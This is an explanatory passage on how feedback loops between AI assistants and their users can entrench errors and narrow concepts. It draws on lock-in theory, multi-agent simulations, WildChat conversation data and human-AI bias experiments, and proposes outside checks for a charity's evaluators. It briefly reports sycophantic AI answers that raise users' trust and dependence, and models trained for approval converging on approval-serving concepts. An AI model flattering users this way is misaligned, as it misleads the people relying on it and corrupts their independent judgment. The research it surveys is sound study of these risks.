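The loop does more damage when people share an early mistake. For example, the charity may at first have had phone numbers only for its most loyal donors, who regret very little. Later calls to other donors would gradually correct the estimate if there were no loop, but the mistake would remain if the loop were above its threshold.

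That mistake is the evaluators' own. In this example, about 91% of the weight in the final belief comes from their measurements and 9% from the assistant's. A bias in the assistant would persist too, and one of the assistant's measurements counts as much as ten evaluators' measurements. But the theorem isn't specific to the model's biases, so using an AI can also entrench errors that a population already had.

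How often real systems pass the threshold is also uncertain. With a million users, a trust of 0.001 in each direction would be enough, if trust stayed the same as the number of users grew. Qiu and colleagues point out that it usually doesn't, since a poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends. If the assistant only averaged its users' confidence, the number of users would cancel out, and lock-in would require people to trust the assistant more than their own evidence.

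The model also assumes that nobody corrects for the feedback loop. An evaluator who knew that the assistant had learned from her judgments could give its answer less weight. Qiu and colleagues argue that people rarely make this correction, because users see language models as objective third parties and developers treat users' preferences as independent evidence.

The share of donors who feel regret is a fact, so the evaluators' beliefs about it can be false. The theorem doesn't apply directly to whether a self-chosen deadline is manipulative, because that question has no agreed true value that people measure with independent errors. Evaluators could still count one another's opinions several times and become too sure to reconsider. But the proof gives no way to tell whether the opinion they settled on was wrong.

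### A simulation with 100 language models

The simulation used opinions in ordinary language instead of numbers. Qiu and colleagues set up 100 agents, each a copy of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and took the topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The agents had views on whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, and whether the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling was the worst thing to happen to American politics. They also had views on whether Justice Ginsburg failed her own ideals by staying on the court after her second cancer diagnosis.

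In each round, every agent consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had access to the group's opinions, and then revised its own opinion. GPT-4.1 placed the opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions about Justice Ginsburg started out divided, averaging near 0.5, but after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The convergence on extremes held in eight runs.

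The instructions probably contributed to this. They described the authority as an expert, specified how much each agent should trust it, and required an "unambiguous stance" after each consultation. One agent initially believed that Ginsburg had lost her legacy through pride. The authority replied that her decision reflected resilience and dedication, and the agent changed sides after that one exchange, even though its trust in the authority was only "slightly elevated". The agents also received no new evidence, and the authority received their opinions through its prompt, not through retraining.

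People may resist convergence better than copies of one model do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews experiments on groups that combine people and AI. When groups revised stories together, AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better. Experiments on the spread of opinions found preliminary signs that mixed networks end up less polarized. The simulation is evidence that language models can persuade one another to agree, but it is a poor guide to how far people would conform.

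### Conversations before and after model updates

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over 12 months. They removed about 98,000 conversations that looked automated. Language models extracted 5.4 million concepts from the rest, and the main analysis uses the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. The study counts any short phrase for a topic or idea, such as "climate change", as a concept, which is much looser than defining a concept as a way of sorting cases.

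The researchers arranged the concepts in a tree, with closely related ones together in small clusters and everything together in one large cluster. To measure diversity, they took random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest cluster that contained both. The ratio for a pair is the size of the whole tree divided by the size of that cluster, and:

diversity = 1 − log(average ratio) / log(size of the tree)

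In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair meets only in the cluster that contains everything, the ratio is always 1 and diversity is 1. If every pair meets within a cluster of 1,000, the ratio is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5. If the pairs are split evenly between these two kinds, diversity is only 0.55, so the measure responds mainly to pairs of closely related concepts.

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. Both trends were statistically significant, but the lock-in hypothesis predicts only the fall. Qiu and colleagues do not settle on a cause. People may have moved certain kinds of work from one model to the other, but the researchers doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

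Their stronger evidence comes from three dates on which the site switched to a newer model version. Most influences on users change gradually, so a sudden downward turn in diversity on one of those dates suggests the update caused it. Diversity turned downward at all three on the main measure. The result for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update was weaker, because four of the six measures the researchers tried showed no significant change, and one of those four pointed upward.

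But an update may also affect conversations because the new version is better at some tasks, refuses other requests or attracts different users. Qiu and colleagues assume that each version had learned from more recent human data, but they can't trace any change in users' messages to what the model learned from earlier users. They describe the findings as early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

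To rule out a change in who was using the site, the researchers also followed individuals among the most active 1% of users. In the main version of this analysis, which covers 181 people, the diversity of their conversations fell after updates. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time if updates had no effect. All six measures showed a decline, and two of the declines were statistically significant. Because the measures largely describe the same conversations, their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate results would be.

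Even a clear fall in diversity wouldn't show that people had adopted an AI's concepts. If everyone starts asking about the same election, their messages become more alike, even though each person judges the candidates as before. Adopting an AI's concepts might also raise measured diversity. If an assistant taught thousands of users to distinguish deadlines that senders choose from those that events impose, their messages would contain an additional concept.

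Recommender systems are the closest precedent, and researchers have studied them for much longer. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments, observational studies and simulations in which these systems create echo chambers, along with studies that found the opposite. Systematic reviews have not resolved the disagreement.

### Learning a bias from an AI

Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence that people learn an AI's bias. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot report a series with 1,401 participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

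Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new sets. The network could do much better, since it reached 96% accuracy when they trained it on correct labels. It amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the researchers gave it correct labels with 3% switched toward "sad", it learned a bias of 3 points. When they gave it random labels with the same slight lean, it answered "sad" every time, because always choosing the more common label gives the fewest errors when nothing in a picture helps to predict the label.

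Preference training can have a related effect on language models. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites measurements by Kirk and colleagues in which this training narrowed a model's outputs toward what annotators agreed on. Users of such a model would then see less variety than there was among the annotators.

A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the initial answers, which were "sad" 49.9% of the time before people worked with the network and 56.3% on average while they did, an effect of 0.84 standard deviations. The share rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. Because people gave these answers before seeing the network's, they must have learned the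 bias and were not just copying.

Other groups of 50 went through the same procedure with answers from people, or with a false label on the source:

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Shift toward "sad" in their own answers, in percentage points | Changed their answer when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| AI | A person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
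| People | A person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

The human sources were less biased than the network, so participants had less bias to learn from them. People who had studied others' answers said "sad" 55% of the time, compared with the network's 65%. Participants' beliefs about the source also mattered. They deferred about equally often to the AI and to people they believed were an AI, but the real AI shifted their own judgment more. The rate at which evaluators accept an assistant's answers is therefore an unreliable measure of how much they are learning from it.

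In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, and worked with three algorithms in turn. One overestimated by 25 points on average and raised people's overestimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points (0.28 standard deviations). An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points (0.32 standard deviations). A third, whose errors were as large as the biased one's but went in both directions, had no clear effect. When 50 other people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks, their bias reached 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's. Another 50 who used only the accurate one cut their average error by 3.6 points.

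The same kind of learning therefore made people's judgments better or worse, depending on the algorithm. People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equally strong effects from both.

Glickman and Sharot also tested images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They asked it for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results were white men. Fifty people looked at these pictures, three at a time for a second and a half. Before and after seeing them, they chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. The share who picked the white man rose from 32% to 38%, while it stayed at about 28% in a control group that looked at abstract patterns.

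These results support each half of the loop, but none of the experiments completed it, because nobody trained a second network on the answers of the people who had picked up the bias from the first. Another round might have increased the bias further, since the network had amplified it from 53% to 65% and these people had reached 61% by the last block. Or people might have noticed that something was wrong. Glickman and Sharot didn't measure how long the learned bias lasts.

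### Related results

No other team appears to have published a direct replication attempt. Collins, in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, complains that many experiments in the field are too small and that fewer than 10% of the papers he has read make their data public. Glickman and Sharot did publish their data, and they chose sample sizes with a power calculation and repeated the dot and image experiments on new participants. But groups of 50 are still small, and an outside replication would help.

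*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides the closest independent support. Participants classified pictures of tissue for an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common, which they could do well on their own. An AI that systematically made the same kind of mistake helped them with 60 pictures, and they then classified 25 more without it. Earlier work by the same researchers had shown that people keep making such an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In the new experiments, which had 616 participants in total, people repeated fewer of these mistakes when they were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time instead of right 80% of the time, or when they were given a general warning about errors and bias. But in the one experiment that included a group with no AI help, people who had used the AI made more errors than that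 group, even with the warning.

Warnings did not reduce the shift in people's opinions in the recent co-writing experiments. One possible reason is that people who count cells can catch the AI's mistakes once they look for them, but they can't check an opinion about the death penalty in the same way. If so, warnings will be least useful for evaluative concepts such as "manipulative".

Vicente and Matute also describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues that is closer to people adopting an AI's concept. A group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuited the model's criteria and started to use them. This happened in practice rather than in a laboratory, but it involved only one group, and the explanation is the researchers' inference.

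An AI can also push against a bias that people already have. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona et al., 2025), 782 people in four experiments chose character traits to describe strangers' faces, first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that fit gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes removed the bias and even reversed it, but people followed them less readily. This suggests that a feedback loop would more easily strengthen a bias that people and the model share than replace people's bias with a new one. However, the experiments measured choices while the advice was on the screen, so people may have been deferring to it without learning anything.

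### Forces against entrenchment

Lock-in can be reversed in the theorem's model. If trust fell from 0.11 to 0.09 in each direction, the inflated confidence would shrink by 19% with each round of feedback, and new evidence would eventually outweigh it. Qiu and colleagues name fact-checking as one force against lock-in, but the evaluators already collect new facts every week, so a few more would make little difference. Fact-checking helps if it shows people that the assistant is wrong and they then trust it less. The warnings that Vicente and Matute tested may have worked this way.

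Trust can also rise for bad reasons. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers increase users' trust in an AI and their dependence on it. A sycophantic assistant can create a loop with just one user. The theorem's condition is then that the user's trust in the assistant, multiplied by the assistant's trust in the user, exceeds 1. The assistant's trust is above 1 if it returns a hesitant opinion with more certainty than the user expressed. If its trust is 1.5 and the user's is 0.8, the product is 1.2.

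This limits what personalization can achieve. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates 100 authors who write with an AI's help. Retraining a shared model on their texts made their language converge further and faster than it did without retraining. Final diversity was about 0.06 when updates used feedback from the whole population, and 0.17 when they used each author's own. Personal models thus preserve differences between people, at least in style, but Qiu and colleagues warn that they merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Evaluators with personal assistants might still disagree with one another, which would give the charity a chance to notice errors, but each evaluator might become harder to persuade.

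Competition between AI companies provides a useful check only if their assistants learn from different people or different evidence. Models that learn from each other's output, or from much the same text, don't meet this condition. Suppose the 100 evaluators split into two groups of 50, each with an assistant that learns only from its own group. At a trust of 0.11, a lap multiplies confidence by 50 × 0.11 × 0.11, or about 0.6, and both groups settle on the truth. If all 100 evaluators consult both assistants, and both assistants learn from all of them, the multiplier is 2.42, double the 1.21 for a single assistant. The assistants' opinions would seem independent to the evaluators, but both would be based on the same phone calls.

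Some AI abilities, such as AlphaZero's skill at chess, don't come from human judgment, and developers now also train language models on mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. A system that relies on such evidence has less reason to trust its users' beliefs, and lower trust can bring the loop below the threshold. People who learn from the system may also improve, as they did with the accurate algorithm in the dot experiment. The charity's assistant could use donation records and surveys, rather than the evaluators' judgment, to estimate how many donors feel regret. But that estimate wouldn't settle whether such deadlines are manipulative, so on that question the assistant still depends on people who may have learned the concept from it.

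## What could check an adopted concept from outside the loop

To check an adopted concept, people need evidence that the assistant didn't shape. Chess players get this evidence from match results, but the charity would have to collect its own.

### Judgments from before the concept arrived

The easiest outside check to set up is an archive. Before introducing the assistant, the charity saves a few hundred letters along with its evaluators' judgments of them. It then scores each version of the assistant against both the archived judgments and current ones. If agreement with current judgments rises while agreement with the archived ones stays the same, people have probably moved toward the assistant. The charity can measure this shift directly by asking evaluators to judge the archived letters again, as long as it allows for how often people change their judgments anyway.

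An archive covers only the kinds of cases people had seen when they made it. If the assistant starts raising money through chat conversations, the January archive contains no judgments of those conversations, so a reward model fitted to it would have to extrapolate from judgments of letters.

Archives also go out of date. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) measured how useful old information is to language models that learn partly from their predecessors' output. In one test, simple models trained only on their predecessors' output lost 80% of their rare words within 12 generations, and keeping every earlier text prevented the loss. In another, a small model learned where 2,000 fictional people lived. Each generation started from its predecessor's weights and trained on 30% fresh text and 70% text written by that predecessor.

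| People who moved between generations | Accuracy with inherited knowledge | Answers naming a former city | Accuracy with only fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 40% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

Inherited knowledge helped people when nobody moved but became a handicap once many did. Likewise, the charity's archive is a good check on questions where donors' lives and fundraising norms haven't changed. When the assistant disagrees with the archive, the charity still has to find out whether the assistant is wrong or the archive is out of date.

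### Evaluators who never learned the concept

Untaught evaluators can judge new letters and follow the news, so their judgments stay current. The charity would randomly choose some evaluators to work without the assistant and compare their choices with everyone else's. This comparison is the closest practical substitute for the do-nothing baseline. The New York experiment used it to show that GPT-4's suggestions had changed people's labels.

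Large shifts are easy to detect this way. If each person makes one comparison, about 15 people per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 73% to 27% in the share who pick letter A, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a fall to only 68% takes about 1,300 people per group, so a small organization could fail to notice a slowly spreading concept for a long time.

Untaught evaluators may also disagree with the others because they are missing something, as Ruth was before the assistant marked her letters. A neutral sorting exercise like the one described earlier could help identify which disagreements come from ignorance.

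Keeping the group untaught is also difficult. Its members talk to colleagues who use the assistant, and they read letters from other charities that use it. Ordinary quality control can make this harder, because a charity that drops evaluators who often disagree with the majority may be dropping the people who haven't adopted the concept. Le found a similar effect in text. When each generation of a language model trained on the half of its predecessor's output that the predecessor rated most likely, only 5% of the original coverage of rare words survived, compared with 57% when the half was chosen at random.

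### Outcomes described without the new word

Evaluators who have adopted a concept can still answer questions that don't mention it. The charity could describe what happened with letter A and ask whether to send it again, instead of asking whether it is manipulative. The description could read: "A donor offered to match gifts until Friday. Of 1,000 people who received the letter, 60 gave, and 9 of those later said they had felt rushed."

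Suppose half the evaluators, chosen at random, read this description, and the other half read it with the word "manipulative" added. If 60% of the first group and 27% of the second would send the letter again, the word accounts for the 33-point difference. The evaluators may be applying a rule against anything called manipulative without objecting to what the letter did. If only 27% of each group would send it again, the evaluators' objection doesn't depend on seeing the word.

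That result wouldn't rule out the assistant's influence, because people can use a concept without its name, as the grandmasters did. Evaluators who have absorbed the assistant's dislike of self-chosen deadlines may react to "until Friday" in any description.

Someone also has to choose which facts go into the description. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) notes that an abstraction leaves out details that don't matter for its purpose, so its quality depends on the questions people use it to answer. A frictionless plane works well for predicting how a ball rolls but not for studying how the surface wears. The description of letter A is also an abstraction. Mentioning that the charity and its donor picked the date introduces the assistant's distinction, but omitting it may hide what is wrong with the letter. Donors could write the descriptions, or evaluators could ask for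 whatever facts they want. Even with a complete description, evaluators would still have to decide whether 9 rushed donors out of 60 is too many.

### Records of where a concept came from

The charity could also log which explanations each evaluator saw, when, and from which version of the assistant. If 70 of 100 evaluators learned the wider meaning of "manipulative" from the assistant and 30 reached it by reading donors' complaints, the agreement of the 30 is better evidence. The log would help the charity avoid counting the other 70 as independent opinions.

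Automatic logs are a better record of whether an evaluator got a concept from the assistant than the evaluator's memory, since people often don't notice what they pick up from a chatbot. But logs can miss a concept that reaches the evaluator indirectly, through a colleague who got it from the assistant or through a regulator's guidance drafted with the assistant's help.

Telling people where an idea comes from may do little to stop them from adopting it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, one group of annotators saw GPT-4's labels under the heading "Suggested tags from AI", while another saw the same labels with no mention of AI. Both groups adopted the labels to a similar extent. Even if disclosure doesn't change people's judgments, it is still useful to the developer who later analyzes them.

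An origin is also no verdict, and a charity that discarded every concept that began with the assistant would lose the good ones.

### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

AI labels are cheap and human labels are expensive, so statisticians have worked out how to use a few human labels to correct many AI ones. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this to preference training. Both a person and an AI judge a small set of pairs, and the difference between them is an estimate of the AI's bias. For a training penalty like the one in the Bradley–Terry model, the correction is:

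corrected penalty = penalty on AI labels − (penalty on AI labels − penalty on human labels, for the pairs with both)

The bracket also has weights, in case the answers in the human sample came from a different model.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with percentages. Suppose an AI judges 10,000 pairs of letters, where one letter in each pair has a deadline the sender chose. It prefers that letter in 50% of them. The charity's evaluators and the AI both judge another 500 pairs:

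| | Before people adopt the AI's concept | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI prefers the deadline letter, 10,000 pairs | 50% | 50% |
| AI prefers the deadline letter, 500 pairs | 52% | 52% |
| People prefer the deadline letter, same 500 pairs | 72% | 56% |
| AI's estimated bias, in percentage points | −20 | −4 |
| Corrected estimate | 70% | 54% |
| Pairs on which people and the AI disagree | 24% | 6% |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate, in points | 2.1 | 1.2 |

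The correction removes the AI's bias until people adopt the AI's concept. After that, the human labels contain most of the same bias, so the correction leaves that part in place. The AI then seems less biased, although its labels haven't changed.

The second estimate also looks more precise, because people and the AI disagree less. The same is true in the theory of Xia and colleagues. In their bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one, the term for the human sample grows with the square root of the ratio of the disagreement rate to the number of human labels. If disagreement fell from 24% to 6%, a developer could keep that term the same with a quarter as many human labels. Adoption could therefore lead a developer to collect fewer human judgments just when the existing ones had stopped being independent.

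The framework defines the target as whatever people prefer and treats their labels as accurate, so its mathematics would correctly recover the 54%. The framework's paper says that future work should relax the assumption that human comparisons are "independently obtained", but this may mean independent of one another. To serve as an outside check, the method needs comparisons that are independent of the AI.

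The experiments couldn't test this. The main ones flipped 40% of a set of labels at random to imitate AI errors, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. For summaries of forum posts, a model trained with the correction beat reference summaries 79% of the time, compared with 65% for one trained on the uncorrected mixture and 80% for one trained entirely on true labels. But random flips aren't biased toward any concept. In another test, a small language model supplied the biased labels and a larger one from the same family stood in for people.

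The method would help the charity more if the human sample consisted of untaught evaluators. A few hundred of their judgments could then correct thousands of AI labels, and the estimate would stay near 70% as long as the evaluators stayed untaught.

### Whether good concepts converge

All these anchors depend on finding human judgment that the AI hasn't influenced. Another approach is to check whether learners who had no contact with the AI arrive at the same concept. Two people who watch different halves of a long series of flips of a bent coin will estimate nearly the same bias, because both halves reflect it. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many concepts are like this because the world has structure that very different learners will find.

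*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* gives water as an example of a concept that peoples on different continents formed without shared schooling. They all knew it as something that one can drink and that flows, freezes and boils. When people have had similar experiences, a few examples are enough to pass a concept on, whereas explaining "horse" to people who have never seen one takes a long description. But people can take time to converge on a concept, and its boundaries move. Greek astronomers long used separate names for the morning star and the evening star before they recognized both as one object, now called Venus.

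Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about an environment but may explain it with different hidden variables. They prove conditions under which one agent can be sure that its variables are a function of the other's, so that translation is possible. The result holds even when the conditions are only approximately met. However, the theorem assumes that the agents already agree in their predictions, and it does not show how often real learners reach that agreement.

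In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related hypothesis about neural networks, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. A network represents each item, such as a photo or a caption, as a list of numbers. The hypothesis is that these representations grow more alike as networks become more capable, even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of reality.

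*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the measured similarity between networks was an artifact of their size. Many similarity scores rise when the lists of numbers get longer, even for unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. That means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 1,600 for two 40-layer networks, so larger networks have more chances to match well by luck. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for both effects by shuffling the items so that, for example, photos no longer lined up with their captions, and counting only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced.

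After this correction, the trend toward overall similarity largely disappeared. The networks still placed the same items close together, but the distances between those items differed. Given a set of letters, two such networks might both place letter A next to other matching offers but at different distances from an outright threat. This kind of agreement supports the existence of a cluster but doesn't determine where a category like "manipulative" should end.

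Researchers still dispute the result. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting for picking the best layer can itself remove the overall trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures of neighbors and of overall similarity differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, warns that larger models offer more room for spurious correlations that look like a shared grasp of reality.

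### Agreement among models trained on the same text

If the charity asked several companies' models whether letter A is manipulative, their agreement would not be enough to confirm the answer, because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

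Using better models as the outside check may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more alike in their errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models estimate unknown quantities. On one data set, pooling the estimates of 15 models didn't reduce their bias at all, though it would have reduced it by a factor of about 3.9 if the models' biases had been independent.

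Shared training text is an obvious possible cause of correlated errors, since most large models learn from much of the same internet. But hard questions or mistakes in the answer key would also produce them, though the study of estimates found that key errors were not the main source there. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. With correlations that high, averaging three forecasts improves accuracy about as much as having 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation would arise even without shared text. For example, two forecasters who answer "50%" to everything have perfectly correlated errors because they miss by the same amount, in the same direction, on every question.

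Models from different companies may also agree on an adopted concept because they learned it from the same text. If fundraisers start to call self-chosen deadlines manipulative and write about it online, the next models from every company will learn that usage. Their agreement would then trace back to the first assistant, so it wouldn't be independent support for the concept. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to agreement among AI judges whose errors are correlated, but estimating that correlation requires cases where someone knows the right answer.

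A stronger test would use learners with less in common. The charity could try models trained only on text from before the assistant's release, or a model trained on donation records without any opinions about fundraising. It could also ask people in countries with different traditions of giving to sort the letters. If they separated self-chosen deadlines from the others without prompting, the assistant probably didn't invent the distinction. This works only while those people aren't using the same assistant. Even independent learners can make the same error if they share a point of view. Many cultures believed that the sun circled the earth because they all watched it from the ground.

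### Descriptive and evaluative concepts

Learners converge on the same concept of water because a bad one leads to bad predictions. Prediction errors can similarly correct the concept "the sender chose the date" if deadlines chosen by the sender affect when people give or whether they complain. It is less clear what would correct a learner whose concept of "manipulative" was too broad, since that learner could predict donors' behavior perfectly and still condemn letters that are fine.

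Two models can also agree on what counts as "manipulative" only because both predict how people use the word. The models would agree just as much if the assistant had changed how people use it.

A supporter of convergence could answer that evaluative concepts serve purposes, and learners with the same purpose may find the same concepts. For example, any community that relies on promises has a use for a concept of breaking them. This fits the idea that an abstraction is good or bad relative to the questions people ask, but people can still disagree about which questions to ask. A fundraiser wants to know what will bring in money, while a donor wants to know what they will regret, and each may settle on a stable concept that the other rejects. AI models trained to win users' approval might also converge on concepts that serve that purpose.

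None of the research on representations tests evaluative concepts directly. For now, convergence is a reasonable way to check whether a distinction exists in the letters, but a poor way to judge how much weight it deserves.

### Why some people must keep finding out for themselves

Every check so far depends on people working without the assistant at least some of the time, which they have little reason to do. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described the underlying problem in a model of a changing environment. Individuals can learn the best behavior for themselves or copy someone else, which takes less effort. Copiers are better off while most people are learning for themselves, so copying spreads. But as it spreads, fewer people notice when the environment changes, and copied behavior goes out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers are no better off than learners, and at that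 point the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI to Rogers' model. In its simulation of 1,000 agents, the best behavior has a 1% chance of changing at each step. An agent who learns alone finds the best behavior about 63% of the time. An agent who asks the AI finds it as often as the population did on average at the previous step, because the AI learns from everyone. About 58% of the population ended up with the best behavior with or without the AI, and making the AI easier to use relative to other sources didn't change that.

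They then tried several remedies:

- Blocking the AI whenever agents would do better alone greatly reduced how much they relied on it, but didn't improve the population's knowledge.
- Letting agents reject a wrong answer and learn for themselves did improve it. If the AI is right 58% of the time and a person's own attempt succeeds 63% of the time, one or the other succeeds about 84% of the time.
- Letting the AI gather its own evidence helped when it was cheap and usually successful. When the AI was often wrong, this made the population worse off unless people checked its answers.

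In another version, each use of the AI reduced an agent's own ability to learn by a tenth, leaving about 35% after ten uses. The population then settled at a lower level of knowledge than when agents checked the AI without losing skill. When agents could also learn from other people, at a higher penalty, they gradually began to do so and knowledge stayed high. For the charity, this is a reason to let evaluators keep learning from one another as well as from the assistant.

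Le works out how many people must keep finding out. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, finding it out costs c, and each fact changes with probability u between versions of the AI. People who find out end up with 1 − c. If the AI's accuracy is higher than that, more people ask it, fewer write down anything new, and its accuracy falls. It settles at 1 − c, where the share of training text that must come from people's own findings is:

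u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u))

With c at 0.3 and u at 0.05, the AI is right 70% of the time and 12% of the text must be fresh. If the AI itself writes 60% of the text, about 31% of people must keep finding things out themselves to supply that 12%. An AI that repeats whatever most of its sources say needs 32% fresh text, because a new fact must first appear in a majority of those sources. The paradox is weaker when c differs between people. If c is spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, the average person ends up with 0.84 instead of 0.70, and the gains go to those for whom finding things out is hardest.

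How quickly the AI retrains also matters, though two models seem to disagree about whether faster is better. Collins and colleagues found that an AI that updates too rarely harms the population, especially in a fast-changing world. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, prove that an AI that updates too quickly can't reliably improve people's beliefs across a range of social networks. The results differ because people get different evidence in the two models. Acemoglu and colleagues give each person one observation at the start and none afterward, so fast retraining only recycles beliefs the AI has already influenced. In the simulations of Collins and colleagues, people keep learning about a changing world, and updates pass on what they learn. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that several systems, each learning from people who know a particular topic,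 do better than one system that pools everybody's beliefs.

All of this is theory and simulation, and it assumes that the world has a right answer that people can discover. Le finds that people can escape the paradox if checking the AI's answers takes little effort. With c at 0.3, checking is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is below 0.21. At 0.05, it raises people's average result from 0.70 to 0.93. The charity can easily check the assistant's claim about how many donors feel rushed by phoning some of them. To check its claim that letter A is manipulative, an evaluator would have to put in about as much thought as if the assistant had never answered, so in this model nobody would do it unless the charity paid them to.
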